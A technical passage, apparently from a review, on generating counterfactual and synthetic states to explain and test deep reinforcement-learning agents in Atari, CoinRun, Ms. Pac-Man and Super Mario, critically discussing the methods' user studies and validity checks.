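An adversarial perturbation is a change to a network's input, often too faint for a person to see, that alters its output. It satisfies the formula above as well as removing a ghost does.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the agent's scores for its two best actions differ by 0.25, and changing any of the 28,224 numbers in the observation by one unit would change this gap by 0.001, some upward and some downward. Pixels range from 0 to 1. If every pixel changes by the same amount ε, each in the direction that closes the gap, the action flips at

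ε = 0.25 / (28,224 × 0.001) ≈ 0.009

This change is about 2 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, which nobody would notice. Suppose instead that an object covering 150 pixels disappears from all four frames, which changes 600 numbers by 0.5 each. If all 600 changes reduce the gap, it shrinks by 0.30 and the action flips too. Of the two changes, a person can learn something about the game only from the missing object.

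What a flip means therefore depends on what changed and on whether a good player would also have changed the action.

| Change in the frame | Would a good player switch actions? | What the flip suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing a person would notice | No | The agent's choice is fragile in this state |
| A visible detail that has no effect on the game | No | The agent relies on something irrelevant |
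| An object that matters in the game | Yes | The agent responds to that object |
| Something the game could never show | Unclear | Little, since training never covered such a frame |

The Breakout agents whose scores collapsed when the bricks changed colour belong in the second row.

Olson and colleagues point out that the probability of a′ can be high for images that people immediately recognize as fake, and for adversarial examples that look identical to the original. Because a high probability doesn't rule out either problem, they evaluated their counterfactual states with people.

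### Separating the action from the rest of the frame

Like Rupprecht and colleagues in their search for extreme states, Olson and colleagues use a generator, but they start each search from a particular frame. Their agents learned with A3C, a relative of A2C in which several copies of the agent play and learn in parallel. Olson and colleagues split the agent network into two parts. The first, A, turns an observation s into the 256 activations of the last hidden layer, written z = A(s). The second, π, turns z into a probability for each action.

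The agent then played 25 million steps, with a random action 20 percent of the time, to produce training data for four further networks.

The encoder E compresses the current colour frame into 16 numbers, and the generator G rebuilds the frame from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Their shared loss is the reconstruction error:

L_AE = ‖G(E(s), π(z)) − s‖²

The aim is to later change the action probabilities while keeping E(s) fixed, and see how the frame changes. But with this loss alone, the generator did not use the action probabilities, because the 16 numbers in E(s) were enough to rebuild the frame.

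The discriminator D fixes this by trying to predict the agent's action probabilities from E(s). The encoder trains against it, with a loss that rewards uncertainty in D's prediction:

L_Adv = −λ · H(D(E(s)))

H is the entropy, which is highest when the prediction gives every action the same probability. If the encoder succeeds, E(s) describes everything in the frame except what relates to the agent's choice. The generator then has to get the missing information from the action probabilities.

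The weight λ sets the size of the changes. A low λ leaves the counterfactual state almost identical to the original, and a high λ distorts it. Olson and colleagues set λ to 50 for most agents.

The last network is a Wasserstein autoencoder. Its encoder E_w compresses the agent's 256 activations into a code of 128 numbers, and its decoder D_w restores them. A penalty on the distribution of the codes reduces the number of "holes", which are points that decode to activations the agent would never produce. When Olson and colleagues had the agent act on activations that had passed through this autoencoder, its average score stayed the same, so the compression keeps the information the agent needs to choose its actions.

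Small objects are easily lost here too, as when the plain VAE left out the ball in Pong. Olson and colleagues therefore ignore the error in any pixel within 2 brightness steps of its correct value, so that tiny background errors don't outweigh a missing bullet.

#### The search and its stopping point

To produce a counterfactual state, the method follows these steps:

1. Compute the agent's activations for the frame and compress them to a code, w₀ = E_w(A(s)).
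2. Use gradient descent to find a nearby code w that makes a′ likely.
3. Decode w into activations and compute the agent's action probabilities from them.
4. Give the generator these new probabilities, together with the original E(s).

One might try to skip the search and simply set the probability of a′ to 1. Olson and colleagues avoid this because the agent rarely produces such probabilities, so the generator could draw an unrealistic frame. The second step minimizes

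‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(w), a′))

The distance term keeps the code close to the original, and the logarithm falls as a′ becomes more likely. This is a relaxed version of the original problem. The search may go well past the point where the action flips, because raising the probability of a′ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the logarithm from −0.69 to −2.30, which offsets an increase of up to 1.61 in the squared distance. If a′ is hard to make likely, the search may also stop before that point.

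A bigger problem is that the method never runs the agent on the generated frame. The search guarantees at most that the decoded activations favour a′. Whether the agent would choose a′ when shown the frame depends on how well the generator has learned the link between pictures and probabilities, and no loss term measures this.

The generator also learns from recorded play which screens go with which actions, so it may change anything that tends to accompany an action, even if the agent doesn't use it. In one Crazy Climber example, it changes a climber in position to move sideways into one whose legs are ready to move up. The agent may use the legs to choose its action, or they may simply be part of how the screen looks when it climbs. One can test this by copying each changed region into the original frame separately and checking which ones flip the action.

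#### Good and bad examples

In one Seaquest example, the submarine turns around and fires only if a new enemy appears on its left, which is sensible. In Q*bert, the agent jumps up and left if the cube to its upper right is yellow, which means the agent has already visited that cube.

The method also makes obvious errors. One Seaquest frame shows two submarines, although no frame in the training data does. The 16 numbers probably still encoded the old position while the new probabilities fitted another, so the generator drew both. Small objects such as the shots in Space Invaders sometimes disappear. Olson and colleagues warn that this could matter more in Pong, where the ball is just as small. A simple program could count the objects in each frame and reject frames with a duplicated or missing player.

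### Finding the agent that cannot see its own ship

In 2019, Olson and colleagues tested the method on Space Invaders by asking 30 people who were not experts in machine learning to rate how real 30 images looked on a scale from 1 to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97, counterfactual states 4.00 and images from a simplified generator 1.93. The gap between real frames and counterfactual states was not statistically significant, but it was almost a full point, so the test doesn't show that the two look equally real.

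Olson and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own understanding of the agent before and after seeing ten counterfactual states. The rating rose for 15 people, fell for 8 and stayed the same for 7 (p = 0.098). This is weak evidence of a benefit, and people can misjudge their own understanding.

The 2021 study replaced the self-rating with a task that has a correct answer, identifying which of two agents was flawed. Making a suitable flawed agent was harder than expected. An agent that could see only half the screen stayed in that half, and one that could not see bullets hid under the barriers, so people could spot both by watching them play. Removing the barriers from view made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. Olson and colleagues then hid the agent's own ship from it. After 160 million training steps, this agent scored about as well as the normal one,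 and people could not identify it by watching.

The 60 participants played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent and guessed which one had a malfunction. Each then looked at 20 explanations, ten per agent, each made up of the original frame, a changed frame and an image highlighting the differences. For 30 people, the changed frames were counterfactual states. The other 30 saw real frames from a recording of 25 million steps, chosen because the agent took a different action in them and its activations were closest to those for the original frame. All participants then saw a tally of their own answers about which objects each agent noticed, and guessed again.

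| | Generated counterfactual states | Closest real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flawed agent after the videos | 17 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Found the flawed agent after the explanations | 27 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Also named the flaw correctly | 60 percent | 17 percent |

A person guessing at random would find the agent and name the flaw 12.5 percent of the time. One passage of the 2021 paper says that the real frames also helped significantly, but the paper's counts fell from 19 to 14. The fairest comparison is between the two groups after the explanations, because by then everyone had watched the same videos and had the same practice. A difference as large as 27 versus 14 would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand studies.

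Real frames did worse because even the closest match was often quite different. Some showed an extra alien on the far side of the screen, and others showed a game that had just restarted. In one, the flawed agent's ship was in a different position, which hid the flaw people were looking for.

The ship never moved in the generated states, which revealed the flaw. The method makes this likely because a blind agent's action probabilities contain little information about where its ship is, so the encoder has to store the position for the generator to draw the ship correctly. Changing the probabilities then leaves the ship in place.

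The result is strong for this flaw, but the task suits the method. Participants knew that one agent had a faulty sensor and could not see one of four kinds of object, so they only had to notice what stayed still. Olson and colleagues also raised λ to 100 for the flawed agent to make the changes easier to see, so some of the difference between the two sets of pictures came from the settings. Most flaws described earlier, such as the Seaquest agent's neglect of its oxygen, involve objects that the agent can see but handles badly.

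### Translating a frame from one action to another

Huber and colleagues treat the problem as image translation, which can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while keeping the background. Their method, GANterfactual-RL, groups frames by the agent's action, so that frames in which it moves left form one group and frames in which it moves right form another. It then learns to translate a frame from one group to another. The method is based on StarGAN, an existing network for translating images between several groups.

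A generator G takes a frame s and a target action a′, and returns a new frame. A second network, the critic, has two outputs. One measures how real a frame looks, and the other, D_cls, estimates which action the agent would take in it. The generator's loss has three parts:

L_G = L_adv + λ_cls · L_cls + λ_rec · L_rec

L_adv falls as the generated frames look more real to the critic. The other two terms are

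L_cls = −log D_cls(a′ | G(s, a′)) and L_rec = ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁

L_cls is small when the critic assigns the new frame to a′. L_rec penalizes any difference between the original frame and the result of translating it to a′ and back to a, which discourages the generator from changing anything else. Huber and colleagues set λ_cls to 1 and λ_rec to 10.

The method needs only recorded frames labelled with the agent's actions, not the agent's weights or activations, so it works with any kind of agent. Huber and colleagues applied it to agents trained with DQN, ACER (a policy method that reuses stored experience) and A3C. It also avoids one source of adversarial perturbations, because the generator gets no gradients from the agent and cannot adapt to that network's weaknesses. The generator could still learn faint patterns that mislead the critic, and the round trip may encourage them. If the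 generator erases a ghost, it has to redraw it in the same place on the way back, so some trace of the position must remain in the frame.

The recording needs preparation because it contains many repeated frames and the agent chooses some actions far more often than others. Huber and colleagues discarded the steps with random actions, removed duplicates and evened out the number of frames per action. For one Ms. Pac-Man agent, this cut 400,000 frames to 40,580. For another, skipping the preparation lowered the share of generated frames that produced the intended action from 59 to 45 percent.

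### How often does the action really change?

Huber and colleagues compared GANterfactual-RL with Olson's method on five agents. They gave the generated frames back to the agent, which Olson's method does not do. Three of the agents played Ms. Pac-Man. The blue-ghost agent was trained on the normal game score, the power-pill agent earned points only for power pills, and the fear-ghost agent earned a point for every step it survived. The other two were Olson's normal and blind Space Invaders agents. Each cell lists the figure for GANterfactual-RL first and the figure for Olson's method second.

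| Agent | Agent takes the intended action | Colour values left exactly unchanged | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, blue ghost | 59% / 28% | 73% / 33% | 0.011 / 0.085 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, power pill | 49% / 20% | 70% / 32% | 0.011 / 0.566 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, fear ghost | 46% / 20% | 45% / 32% | 0.013 / 0.020 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% / 18% | 97% / 89% | 0.011 / 6.180 |
| Space Invaders, blind | 53% / 17% | 96% / 94% | 0.011 / 0.020 |

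The figures for Olson's method are close to chance. Huber's Ms. Pac-Man agents have five actions and the Space Invaders agents have six, so if each action is the target equally often, frames unrelated to the target would match it 20 percent of the time in Ms. Pac-Man and 17 percent in Space Invaders. Only the blue-ghost agent's figure is clearly above that. GANterfactual-RL does much better, but between 30 and 54 percent of its frames still fail to produce the target action.

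Part of the failure may come from the test. The agents take four frames as input, but both methods generate only one, so Huber and colleagues filled the observation with four copies of it. Nothing moves in such an observation. An agent that reads the direction of a bullet or a ghost from its movement might therefore choose a different action even on four copies of the original frame. Testing the agents on those copies would show how much of the failure comes from the missing movement.

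The share of unchanged values can also mislead, because it treats a value that shifts by one step out of 255 the same as one that flips from black to white. In Ms. Pac-Man, Olson's method altered about two thirds of the values, yet the average change was below 1 percent of the brightness range, so much of the change must be faint. GANterfactual-RL is faster because it needs a single pass through the generator, while Olson's method runs a new search for each image.

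Given these numbers, participants in the Space Invaders study probably identified the blind agent without seeing many valid counterfactual states, since most of the frames would not have made the agent take the stated action. Seeing the ship stay still was enough. GANterfactual-RL also leaves the ship in place for the blind agent and sometimes moves it for the normal one.

### Better understanding, lower satisfaction

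Recognizing an object that never changes is a limited use of counterfactual states. Huber and colleagues used their three Ms. Pac-Man agents to test whether these states also help people understand different strategies.

The user study had 90 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and divided into three groups. For each of three agents, everyone saw five important states, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the action the agent took in each. The control group saw nothing else. The other two groups also had a slider under each state that gradually turned it into a counterfactual state, made by Olson's method for one group and by GANterfactual-RL for the other. Participants then chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy. They got a point if they picked the right object and no wrong ones, for a maximum of 3 points across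 the three agents.

The control group averaged 0.80 points, the group with Olson's states 1.18 and the group with GANterfactual-RL 1.65. The GANterfactual-RL group scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.001) and the group with Olson's states (p = 0.038). Olson's states also seem to have helped, but Huber and colleagues expected the opposite and used a one-sided test in that direction, so the study doesn't establish that they did.

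In another task, participants chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. This measures calibrated trust, or trust that matches what an agent can actually do. Neither kind of counterfactual state made a significant difference. Huber and colleagues suggest that people also need to know the game well to judge which strategy suits a goal. The fear-ghost agent lasted about 6,490 steps on average and scored 944 points, while the blue-ghost agent lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036, but many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

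Satisfaction didn't improve either. In the strategy task, the control group rated the explanations 3.77 on a five-point scale, significantly higher than the 3.20 from the group that saw Olson's states (p = 0.004). A test of whether people who saw GANterfactual-RL states were more satisfied than the control group gave p = 0.996, which suggests that they were less satisfied. Participants in both groups that saw these states complained about artifacts in the images.

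The improvement in understanding may be somewhat overstated. Huber and colleagues excluded people who never looked at the counterfactual states, which could not remove anyone from the control group. After all exclusions, 30 people remained in the control group, 28 in the group with Olson's states and 23 in the GANterfactual-RL group. The people removed were probably less careful than average, so the GANterfactual-RL group may have been more attentive than the control group.

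The generated images themselves probably weakened the results. If the rates in the table hold for the 15 states in the study, only about half of the GANterfactual-RL images would have made the agent choose the action written above them. Checking this takes one run of the agent per image, and a program could generate several candidates and show only those that pass. Nobody has tested whether people would understand the agents better, or trust them more appropriately, if every image passed this check.

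### Realistic frames that mislead an agent

Sun and colleagues use the same kind of change to attack agents. Their diffusion model generates realistic frames that mislead an agent. Earlier attacks mostly added faint noise to the whole frame. Such noise cannot move a car or erase a pedestrian in the image, and some defences can remove it.

Sun and colleagues' definitions are also useful for counterfactual states. A state is valid if some policy can reach it from the start of the game, and realistic if it is within a small distance of a valid state. A frame is history-aligned if it fits the agent's recent observations. Olson and Huber's counterfactual states are meant to be realistic but have no history, since each is a single frame. In Atari, pixel distance is a weak test of realism, because a Pong frame with two balls is only a few pixels away from a valid one.

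In Pong, altering every frame lowered a DQN agent's score from 21 to −21, the worst possible result. In Freeway, the score fell from 34.1 to 1.2 with every frame altered, and to 19.6 with at most a quarter of them altered. Agents with defences against noise scored between 10.2 and 22.0 in Freeway when every frame was altered. The highest of these scores is about what one of Norton's agents scored without using the screen, so even the best-defended agents may have gained little from what they saw.

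Not all of this loss is fragility. In one driving simulator example, the altered frames no longer show the pedestrians at a crossing, and the agent drives on. A careful human driver who saw only these frames would also drive on. Fragility, in the sense of the table above, means that the agent switches actions when a good player looking at the same frame would not. To measure it, one could show the altered frames to skilled players or a stronger agent and count how often only the attacked agent makes the bad choice.

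Sun and colleagues also find that no current attack does well at changing what the frame shows, fitting the recent history and staying close to the true state all at once. Designing counterfactual states involves a similar conflict. Removing the ghost from only the newest of the four frames makes the observation inconsistent. Removing it from all four avoids this but makes the change larger.

### How common these methods are

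Few methods generate counterfactual states. In 2023, Huber and colleagues knew of only one earlier method for agents that learn from images, the one by Olson and colleagues. Saulières's survey of work up to 2024 includes 90 works that explain a single choice of action. Counterfactual methods are one type among these, and the survey cites an earlier review that found them under-represented. User studies are also uncommon, appearing in 55 of the survey's 238 papers that deal directly with explaining reinforcement learning, so the experiments by Olson and Huber are more thorough than usual in this respect.

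*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) adapts GANterfactual-RL from games to an agent that moves bicycles between the five stations of a simulated bike-sharing scheme. The state is a list of 38 numbers, such as how many bikes are at each station, so it is easy to check whether a generated state is possible. For example, a station cannot hold more bikes than it has room for.

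The adapted method needed about 16 hours of training, after which it generated each state in less than a millisecond. However, only 82 percent of its states obeyed the rules, even though each state had just 38 numbers and the rules were simple. Three other methods in the comparison always produced states that obeyed the rules, because they searched only among states that the simulator could reach. Each of their searches took between 35 seconds and about three minutes.

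## Generating sequences and states the game can reach

The rules for the bike-sharing agent's states were simple, but an Atari observation has to follow the rules of a whole game, and a generator that learns from pictures can break them while still producing images that look good. The four pictures in an observation may be inconsistent, for example when the ball jumps back and forth between them. They may also be consistent but show a position the game can't reach, such as a Pong rally in progress when one player already has 21 points, the score that ends the game.

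A single observation also covers only about a fifth of a second. The standard Atari network uses only this, but some agents have recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. A neuron in such a network may respond only after an enemy has been approaching for two seconds, which a single observation can't show.

### One picture of the Pong ball

Suppose an 84 by 84 pixel picture of Pong shows the ball in column 44 and row 40, counting rows from the top, and the agent's paddle in column 74, centred on row 40. If the ball moves 3 columns to the right per picture, it reaches the paddle's column 10 pictures later. The correct action depends on how the ball is moving, which the picture doesn't show.

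| Movement per picture | Row where the ball meets the paddle | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right, 2 down | 60 | Down |
| 3 right, 2 up | 20 | Up |
| 3 right, level | 40 | Stay |
| 3 left | None yet | No hurry |

A second picture settles the matter, because the difference between the two positions gives the speed and direction.

Suppose the ball is in columns 44, 50, 41 and 47 of the four pictures. Each picture is a normal Pong screen, but the ball never moves like that in the game. The network still computes Q-values for this observation, and a search will accept it if those values are extreme enough. The generator that Rupprecht and colleagues trained on recorded play probably avoids the worst of these contradictions by imitating that play, but no term in its loss compares the movement between pictures with movement in the game.

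### Connecting the agent to a differentiable simulator

The remedy is to generate a whole sequence with a model of how the game changes from one step to the next. *Saliency as causality*, an undated and unfinished draft by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, explains why this model should be differentiable. When an agent flips a light switch, its visual neurons respond to the light a moment later. The action affects those neurons through the environment, not through a connection inside the network. Agents can also use the environment as a memory. A Q*bert agent, for instance, doesn't need to remember which cubes it has visited, because their colours show it. Backpropagation can trace these influences through a differentiable model, but not through an ordinary game program.

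Sharkey and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the game and connected it to the agent in a loop. In simplified form, the loop is

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ), with oₜ = D(sₜ) and aₜ = π(oₜ)

Here sₜ is the simulator's internal state at step t, D draws the observation oₜ from it, π is the agent, and F computes the next state from the agent's action aₜ. The first state s₀ comes from a latent vector z. The search changes only z, and the rest of the sequence follows from it. To see how a small change in one state affects the next, one adds up two routes:

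dsₜ₊₁/dsₜ = ∂F/∂sₜ + ∂F/∂aₜ · ∂aₜ/∂sₜ

The first term is the state's direct effect on the next state, and the second is its effect through the agent's choice of action. Backpropagation through time multiplies these factors over all the steps to get the influence of the starting point on any later moment.

As an invented example, suppose the state is the vertical gap between ball and paddle, and the agent closes a fifth of it at each step. The direct term is 1 and the agent's term is −0.2, so each factor is 0.8. Over 20 steps the factors multiply to about 0.01, so the starting gap hardly affects the final one because the agent corrects it. With factors of 1.1 instead, the product is 6.7 after 20 steps and nearly 14,000 after 100. Gradients over long sequences can therefore vanish or explode, which limits how far back a search can usefully reach.

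Discrete actions are another obstacle, since a tiny change in the input usually doesn't change the chosen action, so the gradient is zero. Sharkey and colleagues pass gradients through action sampling but don't specify how. One common method feeds the chosen action to the simulator and uses the gradient of the action probabilities in the backward pass.

### What the CoinRun draft shows

Sharkey and colleagues applied the loop to CoinRun, where other researchers had synthesized single observations and got only clouds of colour. Their simulator is a VAE that generates sequences instead of single frames. Its decoder contains the agent, with its weights frozen, and a 1,024-unit recurrent network that learns the game's dynamics. When they replaced the trained agent with an untrained one, or with a program that always jumps right, the dynamics stayed roughly realistic, so the simulator had learned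 something about the game as well as about one agent's behaviour.

The slides for a talk by Sharkey on this approach, *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization* (Chiswick, Braun and colleagues), show the targets that the group optimized:

- a high or low predicted value over the whole sequence
- a predicted value that rises or falls between the first and second half
- a particular series of actions
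- high or low activation of one hidden neuron

A drop in the agent's value estimate can reveal a failure that its earlier estimates did not predict. A search over single observations can find a state with a low value, but it can't show whether earlier estimates had predicted the failure.

Most single neurons in the agent's hidden state were still hard to interpret, even with whole sequences. Sequences optimized for combinations of neurons that tend to fire together looked more meaningful to Sharkey and colleagues. The draft has the placeholder "XYZ" where it should explain what these combinations mean, so readers can't judge this result yet.

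Sharkey and colleagues also used gradients to trace the causes of the agent's actions. In one set of sequences, the agent jumps over a buzzsaw at the 20th step. The gradients attribute the jump partly to the buzzsaw's pixels just beforehand and partly to a buzzsaw-related combination in the hidden state. To test this, the researchers replaced that combination with the one for boxes, on which the agent can safely land. The agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. The researchers report a similar result for chasms with and without an island, but they seem to describe the replacement in the wrong direction. Replacing the island combination with the one for a bare chasm should make the agent more cautious, not less.

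The draft gives no numbers for either test. It mostly calls the modified cases "samples", its usual word for generated sequences, so the tests may have run in the simulator rather than in CoinRun. If so, a simulator error could affect both the interpretation and its confirmation. The other CoinRun researchers' buzzsaw edit, with 10,000 levels per agent, is much better evidence that such interventions work.

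Sharkey and colleagues list several limits. They gave the game a black background to make it easier to learn. Play in the simulator sometimes continued after the agent had reached the coin. CaveFlyer, a game with richer dynamics, seemed too hard for a model of that size. The sequences contain only the agent's most likely action at each step, so they leave out rarer behaviour.

The simulator does not guarantee reachable states either. Its first state comes from a latent vector, and the search can exploit errors in the dynamics, just as it can exploit errors in a single-frame generator. For Atari, a simple check is to start the simulator from a recorded stretch of play, save the emulator's state at the same moment, and send both the same actions. The step at which their frames diverge shows how much of a generated sequence to trust.

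### Running a model of the world backwards

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) also uses a learned simulator to explain an agent, but without optimizing anything. The agent is built on DreamerV3, which learns a simulator, or world model, and trains its policy inside it. Given an action that a person expected the agent to take, the world model predicts the next state. A second model, trained on the same experience in reverse order, then predicts the state that would have come before it. This earlier state is meant to show what the agent would have needed to see to take the expected action.

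They tested the method in a modified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent collects ingredients and makes coffee. After training, they moved, blocked or removed an object, which made the agent fail. Seventy participants watched the failures and chose the cause from 16 combinations of object and event. Those who also saw the generated states were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the others.

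The task suits the method unusually well because Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in one unchanging room, so the generated states largely show that room before it was altered. A plain picture of the original room might have helped people just as much as the generated states, but the control group didn't get one. The study also measured only what people understood. It didn't test whether the agent takes the expected action when it receives the generated state.

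### Synthesizing behaviour to question a reward model

Generated sequences can also test a model of what people want. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, study agents that learn their reward function from a user's labels. The usual approach asks the user about behaviour that the agent has actually produced, which may never include the dangerous cases. Their method, ReQueST, synthesizes behaviour for the user to label as good, unsafe or neutral. It looks for the sequence τ of states and actions that maximizes

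J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

J measures how useful the sequence would be as a question, and p is the sequence's probability under a generative model of the game. J has four versions. The first favours sequences on which several reward models disagree, and the second favours sequences unlike those already labelled. The third favours high predicted reward, to expose behaviour the model wrongly scores as good, and the fourth favours low predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe states.

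Here the search can change every state in the sequence separately, whereas in the CoinRun loop only the starting point is free. The second term discourages states that are inconsistent with each other. If the model predicts the ball's next column with a standard deviation of 1, and the search puts the ball 6 columns away from the prediction, log p falls by 6²/2 = 18. The jump then increases the objective only if it raises J by more than 18 with λ = 1, or by more than 0.18 with λ = 0.01.

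Reddy and colleagues found that the best λ depends on the task. In Car Racing, the method worked best when every state had to be the one the model predicted. In a navigation task, where the agent must reach a goal and avoid a trap, it worked best with λ = 0, which allowed impossible sequences. The agent started far from the trap in training and rarely encountered it, but started right beside the trap in the test. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state and its agent never entered the trap, whereas agents trained on questions about real behaviour failed 75 percent of the time. The researchers had designed the task to produce this difference.

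Asking users about unreachable states can help train a reward model, because the aim is to correct the model everywhere. These states are weaker evidence about an agent, because its errors on screens the game never shows do no harm. All the users in these experiments were programs, so it is unknown whether people could understand the sequences.

### Learned Atari simulators in 2025 and 2026

Most learned simulators of Atari games are built to train agents efficiently. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), agents trained in DIAMOND, the diffusion model by Alonso and colleagues, had a mean score of 1.46 on Atari 100k, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score.

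In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) trained one transformer to simulate 26 Atari games, using about two hours of an expert agent's play from each. Policies trained entirely inside the simulator reached a median score of 0.77 in the real games, where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert. When each game had its own simulator, larger models were sometimes worse, but the joint model, once large enough, kept improving in every game as it grew. Kim used an expert's play because random play never reaches the later stages of games such as Q*bert, and a simulator for examining an agent needs varied data for the same reason.

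Kim's review notes that diffusion models draw small details well but are weaker at long-term dependencies. They can also be slow, because they remove noise in several passes. For Atari, *Horizon Imagination* (2026) reports that a single pass can be good enough. This would help a search through time, since the gradient for a sequence of 20 pictures would go back through 20 passes instead of 100 or more.

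Connecting one of these simulators to an existing agent still takes work. Kim's policies use the simulator's compressed codes as input, but a DQN agent needs 84-by-84 grayscale images. The decoder would have to produce these images without losing the Pong ball.

#### Same events, different action

Counterfactual world models are a newer variant. An ordinary simulator predicts what could happen after an action. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) build models that also receive what actually happened, and predict how it would have differed under another action with the same chance events. The counterfactual states of Olson and Huber do the reverse, changing the picture to find out when the agent would act differently.

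One way to build such a model is to train it on pairs of sequences with the same chance events and different actions. The other way is to start from an ordinary diffusion simulator. This method works out which random noise would have produced the observed picture, then generates again from that noise with the new action. The team tested this on Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti. The error in the generated obstacles was 2.34, against 9.57 for the ordinary simulator, which tends to add new ones. Policies trained with the new method hit 3.8 percent of obstacles, against 7.9 percent for an equivalent method using the ordinary simulator, though the 7.9 percent figure varied widely between runs.

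For Atari, restoring a saved emulator state and playing on with a different joystick action shows exactly what would have happened. A learned counterfactual model would add only gradients.

Kim and colleagues, DIAMOND and *Horizon Imagination* all use simulators to train agents. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) also uses imagined alternatives only during training. Researchers used the CoinRun simulator and Singh's reverse model to examine an agent, but neither involved an Atari game.

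### Searching the real game

The most direct way to get reachable states is to look for them in the game itself. Tappler and colleagues did this for Super Mario Bros. in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their program tries actions one after another, and when Mario dies, it backs up and tries something else until it has found a route to the end of the level. The points on this route where a wrong move led to certain death are the boundary states. If chance plays a part in the game, the program repeats each action

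log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

times, where p is the probability of the rarest outcome and c is the desired confidence of seeing it. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, that is 22 repetitions.

To test an agent, the program replays the route up to a boundary state and lets the agent take over for 40 steps. Two double DQN agents, trained for 80,000 episodes, were tested this way. The one that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10 percent of the tests, and the one with the largest set of actions failed about 38 percent. These failures are convincing because the program's own route shows that survival was possible. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training took days on a cluster.

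| Method | Do the pictures fit together? | Can play reach the state? | Gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over single observations | Not checked | Not checked | Yes |
| Learned simulator, optimized start | As far as the simulator is accurate | Not checked | Yes |
| ReQueST | Depends on λ | Depends on λ | Yes |
| Search in the real game | Yes | Yes | No |

The emulator provides no gradients to show which action sequences would lower an agent's value estimate, and twenty decisions with 18 possible actions each allow about 10²⁵ sequences. A backtracking search looks for deaths, which are easy to detect. It finds situations that are dangerous in the game, whereas Rupprecht's search finds those that the agent rates as extreme. The agent may never reach Tappler's boundary states by its own play, since a different player's actions led to them.

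Methods that generate starting positions need another check, because a generated position may be unsolvable. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five such methods on two control tasks and a driving simulator. It counted a failure only if a second, separately trained policy succeeded from the same position. This rule misses solvable positions that defeat both policies. The paper also found that random testing did better than many of the specialized methods, particularly on simple tasks. A gradient search through a learned simulator should therefore have to outperform random play from saved states to justify training the simulator.

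One could combine gradients with reachability by starting from a saved emulator state and using gradients through the learned simulator to optimize only the next few actions. Replaying those actions in the emulator would lead to a state the game can reach, even if the simulator makes errors. Those errors could make the result less extreme than predicted, but running the agent on the real frames would reveal this immediately, and the agent could continue playing from there.
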